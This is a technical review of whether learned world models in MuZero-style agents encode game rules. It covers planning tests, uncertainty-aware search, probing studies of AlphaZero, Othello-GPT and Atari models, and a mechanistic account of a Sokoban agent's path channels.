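When search used the real rules, extra simulations quickly reduced the disadvantage of a uniform prior, but with the learned model the disadvantage persisted. In Cart Pole, search with a uniform prior needed more simulations with the learned model than with the real rules and ended at a lower score. Even with the policy prior, planning in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander improved on the agent's first guesses much less with the learned model than with the real rules.

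The complete Breakout agents played better with search than without it. That advantage disappeared when random play replaced their value predictions, so much of it may have come from those predictions and not from the dynamics function.

This is good evidence against the idea that these models contain rules a planner can use freely. But the test is severe, because the planner could unroll the model for more steps than were used in training (both numbers are in the last column of the table). The limit was 1.6 times the training length in Cart Pole, 6.4 times in Breakout and 12.8 times in Lunar Lander. Uniform search worked only in Cart Pole, where the ratio was lowest, and only partly. Some of the failure may therefore come from the length of the predictions rather than from unfamiliar actions, since a model that predicts each move almost correctly could still be useless after a hundred steps.

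Another possible objection is that a different planner might have succeeded with the same model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) calls a failure a search error if another planner with the same model, goal and computing budget would have avoided it, and a model error otherwise. The paper's improved planner succeeded more often than the original in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, so some failures that look like faults in a world model are faults in the search. He and colleagues' comparison with the real rules shows that their planner was adequate for a correct model, but a more robust planner might have done better with the learned one.

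### The policy prior as a guard against model error

In AlphaZero, the policy prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves. He et al. propose that in MuZero it also keeps the search among moves for which the model is accurate, because those moves make up most of the training data. They tested this in Cart Pole with agents from early in training (2,000 steps). Value prediction errors were smaller for action sequences searched with the policy prior than for those searched with a uniform prior. They did not report the same test for the other two tasks.

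MuZero's search formula shows how strongly a low prior can keep the search away from a move. An untried move with a prior of 0.0005 scores about 0.02 after 800 simulations and still only about 0.4 after 80,000. MuZero rescales the average values in the tree to run from 0 to 1, so a favoured move will often score higher than that. Even a search a hundred times longer than in training can therefore pass over the untried move, in which case a false rule about it in the model does not affect the agent's play. Good play under these conditions is evidence mainly about the rules for moves that the agent already considers.

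Other researchers build similar guards on purpose. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses a world model to correct a robot's actions, samples candidates close to what the robot's policy would do anyway. The stated reason is that implausible actions take the model outside its training data, where the planner can exploit its errors. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives an error bound for a planner that chooses among learned skills, each standing for a short run of actions. For the first skills the planner samples, the average one-step error is at most the error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the sampled skills and those in training, and is zero if they match. The bound stops applying directly once the planner starts to refine its choices.

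A planner without safeguards selects for the model's errors, because it searches for actions that the model rates highly, including those it overrates. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes this problem in planners that adjust their actions by gradient descent. One of its remedies is to correct the sequences that the planner proposes and train the model further on them.

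MuZero's ordinary training does something similar, but only for some errors. If the model makes a move look too good, the agent will probably play it, and the worse-than-predicted result goes into the training data. But the agent avoids a good move that the model makes look bad, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake. A false rule is therefore most likely to persist if it makes a move look worse than it is.

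Planning can also create errors elsewhere in the agent. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that TD-MPC2 and similar agents persistently overestimate values. They attribute this to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the data, and the policy network, whose actions the value network evaluates during training. Keeping the policy close to the planner's behaviour reduced the number of unfamiliar actions the value network had to evaluate and improved performance substantially, especially on humanoid tasks.

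### What planning adds at test time

He and colleagues suggest that the model may help mainly because training a network to predict several steps ahead gives it better policies and values, rather than because the model is used for planning. A large DeepMind study of MuZero, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, supports part of this suggestion. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained agents with search on eight tasks, then measured how well they did with and without it. In the last column below, 0% is the score of an untrained agent and 100% that of the full agent.

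| Task | With search | Without search | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |
| Go, 9 × 9 (share of games won) | 0.72 | 0.40 | 55.5% |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Sokoban (share of puzzles solved) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
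| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |

The median was 90.3%, and only Acrobot and Go depended heavily on search at test time. Search mattered more during training, where it supplied better targets for the policy and more useful games to learn from. Even when training searches went only two moves deep, agents learned reasonable policies for Sokoban and Go.

A high score in most of these tasks is therefore poor evidence that the agent can plan with its model. A small gain from search also doesn't prove that the model is bad. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator in all the tasks except Go, the median gain over the full agent was only about two percentage points, even with 625 simulations. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator also gave the agent hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. *Beyond Policy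 Alignment* (2026) cites a similar finding that longer lookahead brought diminishing gains for other agents, even with perfect dynamics.

Another experiment by Hamrick and colleagues shows why He and colleagues had good reason to remove the value predictions. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action without consulting the policy prior and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the five possible actions once, yet the agent then played much worse than if it had followed its policy without searching. The simulator's rules were perfect, so the fault lay in the value predictions, which were apparently poor for actions the agent seldom takes. Without the simulator run, the collapse might have looked like proof that the model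 had the rules wrong.

They also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, and scores began to decline only at 3,125 simulations, so the learned model was part of the problem. But even with the real simulator, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes, because their policies and values had not adapted.

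### Why Go looks so much better

MuZero's model supported very long searches in Go, while He and colleagues' models were unreliable after ten steps. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and nobody has isolated their effects.

Go itself may be easier to model than Cart Pole or Lunar Lander. Placing a stone has the same effect almost everywhere on the board and leaves most other stones in place. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every point, so what it learns about a move at one point can carry over to points where the agent has never played. The Cart Pole and Lunar Lander networks in He and colleagues' study had no such structure, and in those games small errors in speed or angle build up over time.

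Scale is another possible explanation. MuZero's Go network trained on 160 times as many samples as the Cart Pole agents and 32 times as many as the Lunar Lander agents. The latent states for those two tasks had only 8 and 10 numbers. However, Hamrick and colleagues' Go network was also fairly small, with six residual blocks, and trained for only 100,000 steps on batches of 16. Search at test time still raised its win rate from 40% to 72%. Search can evidently help in Go without training on MuZero's scale, although the higher win rate doesn't show how accurate the smaller model was.

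The tests were also very different, because the search in Go kept its policy prior and value predictions, while He and colleagues' harshest test removed both. Perhaps MuZero's Go model would fail that test too, since the gains from search in Go might come mostly from comparing value predictions a few moves ahead, along lines the prior already favours. However, searches in Go extend well beyond the five steps used in training, and frequent mistakes along those lines would probably have made MuZero lose games to AlphaZero.

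A uniform-prior search in Go would help settle the question. Every action is always allowed in Cart Pole, but a Go search without a prior would constantly try to place stones on occupied points, so the researcher would have to use the real rules to remove illegal moves throughout the tree. Because Go has hundreds of legal moves per turn, a uniform search might also play badly even with a perfect simulator. The result would therefore mean little unless the researcher ran the same search on the real rules for comparison.

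### Search that estimates its own uncertainty

The policy prior is a crude safeguard because it steers the search away from unlikely moves whether or not the model predicts their outcomes correctly. A better safeguard would estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty about each move, which comes from a lack of data, unlike the uncertainty of a dice roll, which remains however much data there is. *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (2026) points out that MuZero has no explicit mechanism for this. Oren, Spaan and colleagues added one in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022).

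In their method, each new node gets two extra numbers, the uncertainty of its predicted reward and of its predicted value. The search passes these back up the path along with the value. For a path of $T$ steps, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat r_j] \;+\; \gamma^{2T}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat v_T]$$

if the errors are independent. For each action, the search averages $\sigma$ over all the paths through it and replaces the average value $Q$ in its formula with $Q + \beta\sigma$. Suppose move A has a value of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3, and move B has 0.5 and 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the scores are 0.9 and 0.55, so the search prefers A and the agent will learn more about it. With $\beta = -1$, they are 0.3 and 0.45, and the search plays safe with B. Oren and colleagues tested only the exploring version and suggest the cautious one for later work.

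Oren and colleagues' main test was Deep Sea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time, going left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and every step on the one path to it carries a small penalty. On a 40 × 40 grid, ordinary MuZero never found the reward in 20 runs. When its search accounted for uncertainty, it succeeded in all 23 runs, after about 14,000 steps on average. A version that used uncertainty to choose its moves but not inside the search succeeded in 57% of runs. The method also helped AlphaZero to write short programs in a very simple programming language. But AlphaZero has the real rules, so that result doesn't concern a learned model.

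The MuZero agent planned with its learned model, but the result also depended on access to the real rules, as an appendix describes. To find out where its model lacked data, the agent estimated the novelty of each imagined move by counting how often it had really made that move in that state. MuZero's latent states don't identify the real state, so Oren and colleagues ran the true simulator alongside the search to keep track of it.

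A second version did not use the simulator. Oren and colleagues trained its dynamics function to predict the real state, written as a row and a column, instead of using MuZero's usual objective. A separate network could then estimate how unfamiliar each predicted state was. This agent found the reward in 19 of 20 runs, after about 15,000 steps on average. In this case, a latent state that people can read was also more useful to the agent.

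An inspector could use such estimates to see which parts of a model are based on data, and the agent could use them to explore the other parts. They would not show that the model's rules are correct in the well-explored parts. In the corridor with the lamp, an agent could try both actions thousands of times in every combination of cell and colour. Its counts would then give almost no uncertainty anywhere, but MuZero's loss would still allow a model in which the lamp never changes.

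## Probing frozen networks for the state of the game

A probe reads a single quantity from a frozen network, such as the contents of a cell or the height of a ball. This is a narrower task than redrawing a whole board or screen, as a decoder must. Unlike a planning test, a probe also doesn't depend on the search.

### How to train a probe

To find out whether a noughts-and-crosses network represents the centre cell, a researcher would run it on several thousand positions. For each one, the researcher would store the latent state $s$ and a label $y$ for what the cell really contains. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state:

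$$\hat y = \mathbf{w}\cdot s + b$$

The researcher trains the probe by finding the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that bring $\hat y$ closest to $y$, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher then scores the probe on positions it was not trained on.

A linear probe like this can miss information that is present. Suppose one number in the latent state is 1 if the centre holds the mark of the player to move and −1 if it holds the opponent's, and another is 1 when X is to move and −1 when O is. The centre holds an X exactly when the product of the two numbers is 1, and no weighted sum can reproduce a product. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, would learn the product easily.

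A nonlinear probe may compute things that the network has not. Suppose the label is "X has three in a row" in tic-tac-toe. No weighted sum of the nine cells separates won boards from the rest, but a nonlinear probe could learn the winning condition from its labels. It would then succeed on any latent state that contained the board, and the researcher might credit the network with a rule for ending the game that only the probe had learned. Success with a linear probe would be better evidence that the network had computed the result itself.

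Belinkov (2021) reports a disagreement about how complex a probe should be in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Some researchers want the simplest probe possible, while others argue that the most complex one gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. A complex probe seems reasonable for recovering the game state, but a simple one is safer when the quantity being probed is itself the result of applying a rule.

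### Why a high score needs controls

A probe may score well for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Researchers use several controls to check for this:

- Raw input. They train the same probe on the network's input. If it does equally well there, the network may have done no more than copy the quantity.
- Random network. They train the probe on an untrained network of the same design. Random weights scramble the input but often preserve much of its information.
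- Shuffled labels. They give the probe labels that have no connection with the activations. If it still scores well, it is memorising.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed how much the last of these can matter. Its probes read parts of speech from the activations of a language model. The control task gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could therefore have got most of its real score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% but the real score only to 97.2%.

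Even if a probe passes all these controls, the network may not use the information the probe decodes. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes decoded properties that were useless for the network's task. The colour of the lamp in the corridor could be such a property.

### Changing the activation

To test for use, a researcher can intervene. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the researcher moves the activation along it:

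$$s' = s + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

If the network uses the direction to represent the centre cell, it should now behave as if that cell had changed. For example, if the push marks a blank centre as occupied, the policy should stop recommending a move there. The researcher has to work out the expected change in output beforehand, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output somehow. Pushes of the same size in random directions make a good control.

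Erasing a direction, usually called *single-direction ablation*, is a weaker test. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that it can't establish whether a network needs the information. The network may hold the same information in other directions, where a newly trained probe could find it.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known probing study of a game-playing agent is McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). Their network had 20 residual blocks, with 16,384 activations after each. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as whether a player has both bishops. Many concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and they wrote another 116 themselves. They trained a linear probe for every concept, at every block and at many points in training, on up to 100,000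 positions from human games. A penalty forced each probe to use few activations.

Many concepts became readable during training, often starting around step 32,000 of a million. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an $R^2$ above 0.75 by the tenth block after 64,000 steps. In all 12 positions where the probe most overrated White relative to Stockfish, White could take Black's queen.

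These results provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn the rules as MuZero has to. AlphaZero searched with a perfect simulator and had no dynamics function to inspect. Its network also received the exact position as input, so piece counts were easy to read from it even before training.

One result does bear on rules, however. Probes of later blocks were more accurate at detecting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The input encodes where the pieces stand but not how they move, so the network must have computed something about the opponent's possible moves. McGrath and colleagues conclude that it looks at least one move ahead without any search. Evidently, a network can learn consequences of the rules from value and policy targets alone, as MuZero would have to.

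They also warn that a probe may have found something merely correlated with the concept. Interventions are difficult in chess because concepts depend on one another. For example, if a threatened queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. An activation edited to change only one of these facts would represent an impossible position, and the later layers might produce incoherent outputs.

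Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in early blocks and harder in later ones. The network had either discarded the information after using it or encoded it in a more complicated way. In MuZero, a quantity readable inside the representation function may therefore be missing from its output, which is all that the dynamics function receives.

### A board learned from lists of moves

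Othello-GPT received much less information than AlphaZero. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next move in Othello from a list of earlier ones. Its input contained no board or rules, only 60 symbols for the squares where players can move. In Othello, each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

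After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on a random network, so training had added little that a linear probe could read. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the random network.

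Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so its code for black and white swaps at every move. When they relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, the accuracy of a linear probe on the same network rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, which reduced the errors from 16 squares per board to about one square in every four boards.

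Both teams tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They worked out the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, took the network's top $N$ predictions, and counted the wrong and missing moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction to the activations and got a similar result, 0.10 errors.

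These interventions provide evidence about a rule as well as a state, because the predictions changed as Othello's legality rule requires, even on boards that could not have occurred in training. But the interventions don't test the transition rule, because Othello-GPT has no dynamics function that turns one board into the next. It works out each position from the whole list of moves.

Nanda and colleagues also probed whether the latest move had flipped a given disc, which is the nearest thing to a transition. A linear probe detected this with an F1 score of about 97%, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses. Subtracting the probe's direction for a flipped disc made the network predict moves mostly as if the disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit.

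The network's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may use simpler shortcuts when few squares are empty. Other teams have since probed a one-layer version (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023) and larger language models (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025), and both papers support the finding that the networks learn to represent the board. Later work also checks Othello models directly against the rules.

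Unlike Othello-GPT, MuZero trains on games in which a strong player chooses the moves. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares. Skilled play may therefore teach a network less about the board than random play does. But this network trained on only about 112,000 games, and the shortage of data could explain the whole difference.

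### Quantities that nobody labelled

The mistake over colours in Othello shows a general weakness of probes, which is that the designer has to choose a quantity before training a probe to detect it. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In Othello, the wrong labels only made a familiar board hard to read, but a false rule could be harder to find. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses network had learned that a corner becomes unavailable if both players have ignored it for three moves. Probes for the nine cells and the turn could all score 100%, and no one would think to train a probe for neglected corners.

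Some methods search for structure without labels. McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activations into a small number of recurring patterns and looked for positions where each pattern was active. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts. These concepts concern good play rather than the rules, and someone would still have to interpret any pattern that represented a rule.

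### IRIS and DIAMOND in Breakout and Pong

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied probes and interventions to two world models for Atari games. IRIS compresses each screen into 16 symbols, called tokens, and uses a ten-layer transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next screen by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Both are trained to predict screens, which rewards keeping track of everything visible more than MuZero's training does.

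Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game and read the true positions from the Atari's memory. These are the $R^2$ scores for Breakout at the best layer:

| Quantity | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
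| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the raw pixels, so the near-perfect results for both are not evidence of learning. The ball is a better test, and the models seem to do far better than the pixels on it. But a probe that always guessed the average would score about 0, so scores well below 0, which also appeared with shuffled labels, suggest that the probe was overfitting. A stronger penalty on the probe's weights might have made the pixel baseline harder to beat.

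The ball's vertical position matters in Breakout because it determines when the ball reaches the paddle. An $R^2$ of 0.58 means the probe's typical error is about 65% of the ball's usual variation in height. In Pong, which has no bricks, the linear scores for the ball were much higher, about 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

In IRIS, most of this information was there before the model made any predictions. A probe on the component that compresses the screen could already predict the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.83, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. Any rules about how the ball moves would have to be in the transformer. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models change over time, which probes on single frames can't properly measure.

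Zhang also pushed the activations in the fifth layer of IRIS along the probes' directions. Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but the experiment doesn't show this because it measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed correctly. For example, Zhang did not report whether a push that meant "ball further left" led the model to predict a screen with the ball further left. Zhang also didn't compare these pushes with pushes in random directions, which would probably also have had larger effects as they grew. The Othello experiments are much more convincing because they compared the new predictions with the legal moves.

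### The few probes of MuZero itself

Few published studies probe MuZero's latent states. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026, and there seem to be none for EfficientZero or for UniZero, a transformer-based relative of MuZero. Haile trained MuZero on Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down, and compared it with a version that also learned to predict the winner and the players' final ranks. Haile then used linear probes to read seven quantities from 44,179 decisions in 150 games.

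For ordinary MuZero, the $R^2$ was 0.75 for the number of face-down cards and 0.48 for the total of the visible ones. The network received both numbers in its input, so the latent state had either lost some of this information or encoded it in a way that a linear probe couldn't fully read. The $R^2$ for the total value of the hidden cards was below zero. The modified version reached 0.08 for the player's own hidden cards and 0.17 for the opponent's.

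Haile interprets this as a sign that ordinary MuZero discards hidden information. But the average Skyjo card is worth about 5 points, so knowing how many cards are face down is enough to estimate their total value better than by always guessing the average total. A probe that can read the number of face-down cards but not their total value may be overfitting. Haile did not report a random-network or shuffled-label control, or any probe of latent states produced by the dynamics function.

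### From reading a state to testing a rule

All these probes test for the state at one moment, but a transition rule relates one state to the next. The control experiment by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that a model can have a perfectly readable state and bad dynamics. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar gap in trained models. On a block-pushing task, four versions of LeWM had probe $R^2$ values of 0.89 or 0.90 for the state, but their planning success ranged from 49% to 93%.

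A test of a transition rule would use probes on both sides of the dynamics function. For a frozen MuZero network that plays Go, it could run as follows:

1. Train a probe $p$ to read the board from encoded latent states, and select positions that it reads correctly.
2. In each position, choose a legal move $a$, making sure to include moves that the agent hardly ever plays.
3. Apply the dynamics function once and probe the result. Compare the board it reports with the one that the real rules produce:

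$$p\big(g^s(h(o),a)\big) \quad\text{against}\quad T(x,a)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $x$ is the true position and $T$ is the real transition rule.

4. Encode the real next position and probe that too, to see how well the probe could do if the dynamics were perfect.

*ALPS* (2026), a study of world models for simulated control tasks, used much of this design. It applied a frozen probe to predictions one to five steps ahead and compared the errors with those on real future frames. In one task the probe did no better on real frames than on predicted ones, so its errors there could not be used to judge the dynamics.

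In Go, the average accuracy over all points would be misleading. On a 9×9 board, a move without a capture changes only one of the 81 points, so a dynamics function that changed nothing would still get 98.8% of the points right. The researcher should score the changed points separately, and score captures separately from ordinary placements.

MuZero may also encode predicted states differently, in which case the probe would fail even if the dynamics were correct. Training a second probe on predicted states would solve that problem, but if the dynamics function merely stored the old board and the move side by side, the new probe could combine them and produce the right board. The researcher would therefore need to train the same kind of probe on the old latent state and the move, without using the dynamics function. If that probe did just as well, the second probe's accuracy would not be evidence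 that the dynamics function had computed the new board.

Interventions could make the test stricter. Suppose a group of white stones has only two empty points next to it, and Black plays on one of them. The group should stay on the board. The researcher then edits the latent state from before the move so that the probe decodes a black stone on the other point, and applies the dynamics function to the edited state and the same move. The whole group should disappear from the predicted board, and the stones around it should stay.

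## Reading transition knowledge from the weights of a Sokoban agent

A probe can show that a network contains certain information, but researchers have to examine the weights to find out how the network computes it. The learned planner they have come closest to explaining this way is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The network has no dynamics function, but its weights contain part of a transition rule in a form that people can read.

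### A network that plans without a world model

Sokoban is played on a grid of floor and wall squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets +10 for putting every box on a target, +1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for each box it pushes off one, and −0.1 for every step.

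The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three convolutional layers with memory. Each layer stores 32 channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board. For every move, the network runs through all its layers three times, and each run is called a tick. A final part turns the result into a policy and a value.

Training is model-free, so the agent learns from rewards and no part of the network has to predict the next board. The agent also uses no separate search program. Even so, it behaves as if it plans. One DRC solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, and 81.3% when it had six extra steps to compute before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's activations predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent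 often paces in circles before it starts pushing boxes, which gives the network more time to compute.

### Plans that probes can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network would store, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

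Linear probes read both facts from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square, and did far better than probes on the raw observation. Adding the surrounding squares to the probes' input hardly helped, so the network apparently stores the plan for each square at that square.

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, which formed paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes a longer route that worked replaced a direct but blocked one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) describes a similar effect in another recurrent Sokoban model, where a two-layer version began with a less complete plan than a four-layer version but caught up within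 a few moves.

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

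| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results with the random vectors varied widely, but the probes' directions were clearly more effective on average. This is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan. It doesn't show how the network computes where a pushed box will end up, and a transition rule would have to be part of that computation.

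### How a path grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied that question in a DRC trained for two billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that hold planned moves, which they call path channels. Of these, 20 concern boxes, 10 concern the agent, and 29 combine several directions. In a "box right" channel, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Researchers can therefore read much of the plan without a probe, once they correct for channels that are shifted by a square or two or that use negative numbers.

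The weights between these channels are 3 × 3 kernels. A kernel determines how the values around a square in one channel affect the new value at that square in another. Write $P_d(x)$ for the activation at square $x$ in the channel for direction $d$, and $\Delta_d$ for one step in that direction. In simplified form, the kernels make three kinds of addition:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forward:}\quad & P_d(x+\Delta_d) \leftarrow P_d(x+\Delta_d) + w\,P_d(x)\\
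\text{backward:}\quad & P_d(x-\Delta_d) \leftarrow P_d(x-\Delta_d) + w\,P_d(x)\\
\text{turn:}\quad & P_{d'}(x+\Delta_d) \leftarrow P_{d'}(x+\Delta_d) + w'\,P_d(x)
\end{aligned}$$

The turning weight $w'$ is smaller than $w$, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.

Suppose five floor squares lie in a row, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The network plans the pushes roughly as follows:

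1. The first layers detect the box and the target by their colours. They activate "box right" at square 1 and at square 4, from which a push to the right would reach the target.
2. The forward kernel activates square 2, because a box pushed right from square 1 lands there. The backward kernel activates square 3, because a box pushed right from there lands on square 4.
3. The two segments meet, and the path is complete. If another route for the box were competing with this one, the channels for different directions would suppress each other at the same square until the stronger route won.
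4. Other kernels turn the box's path into a path for the agent. For a downward push, for example, they copy the activation to the square above the box, where the agent has to stand.
5. Another set of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square, and the final part of the network selects it.

The transition rule can be read from the position of the large weights. They lie one square away in the direction of the push, the same distance that a push moves a box. This clean pattern is an average over many kernels, but individual kernels are often shifted or include an extra square or two.

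### What stops a path at a wall

These kernels alone would extend a path through anything. The network stops the path by adding negative values at walls and other places where it should end. These values come from the part of the network that processes the observation and from channels that mark fixed features such as targets.

The kernels spread negative values along a path just as they spread positive ones, so a dead end can weaken the moves that led to it. Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a 20 × 20 level. A path grew backward from the target, turned at one wall and ran into another. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the path until an alternative branch took over and led to the box. When they forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the planned path went through the wall.

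Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when the activation for a planned move next to a negative square had fallen by more than half in one step. In channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases, compared with only 48.9% in channels for nearer moves. They suggest that negative values in the channels for nearer moves also serve other purposes, such as suppressing competing routes.

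### How well the account holds up

The labels for the channels passed several tests. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier computation, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did this to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on probes. They found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights.

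A further experiment tested the extension mechanism more directly. The network had trained on 10 × 10 grids, including the outer walls, and its planned paths faded before completion on much larger ones. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 made the paths last longer, and the network could then solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, up from 15 × 15. This result fits the account, but strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so those kernels are evidently not the whole mechanism.

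Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also largely left out the cell state, a second memory in each layer, although replacing it with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by 21%. They don't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They did not turn their description into a program and compare its moves with the network's, so they have no overall measure of how much of the behaviour it explains.

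### Which rules of Sokoban the weights contain

The account supports some of Sokoban's rules much better than others:

| Rule | Evidence in the network |
|---|---|
| A push moves a box one square | Visible in the extension kernels |
| The agent pushes from behind the box | Visible in the kernels that copy box moves to agent moves, with downward pushes as the example |
| A box can't enter a wall | Negative values at walls, supported by interventions |
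| The agent can't pull a box | Implied, since the account includes no mechanism for pulling |
| The agent can't push two boxes at once | Not shown |
| Every step costs 0.1 | Not represented in the path channels |

Negative values stop paths at targets as well as at walls, although pushing a box across a target is legal. A negative value therefore means something like "don't continue here", whether the next move is impossible or just pointless, so negative values at walls are not clear evidence of a learned rule that walls block movement. Low priors in MuZero are ambiguous in the same way.

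The published account doesn't explain how the network applies the rule against pushing two boxes, though it can easily seem to. The network stops paths next to boxes, but the published example concerns the box that the agent is about to push and doesn't show what happens when a second box is in the way. The account also doesn't include a check that the agent has room to stand behind a box. The network may well handle both cases, since it solves most levels, but the mechanism is unknown.

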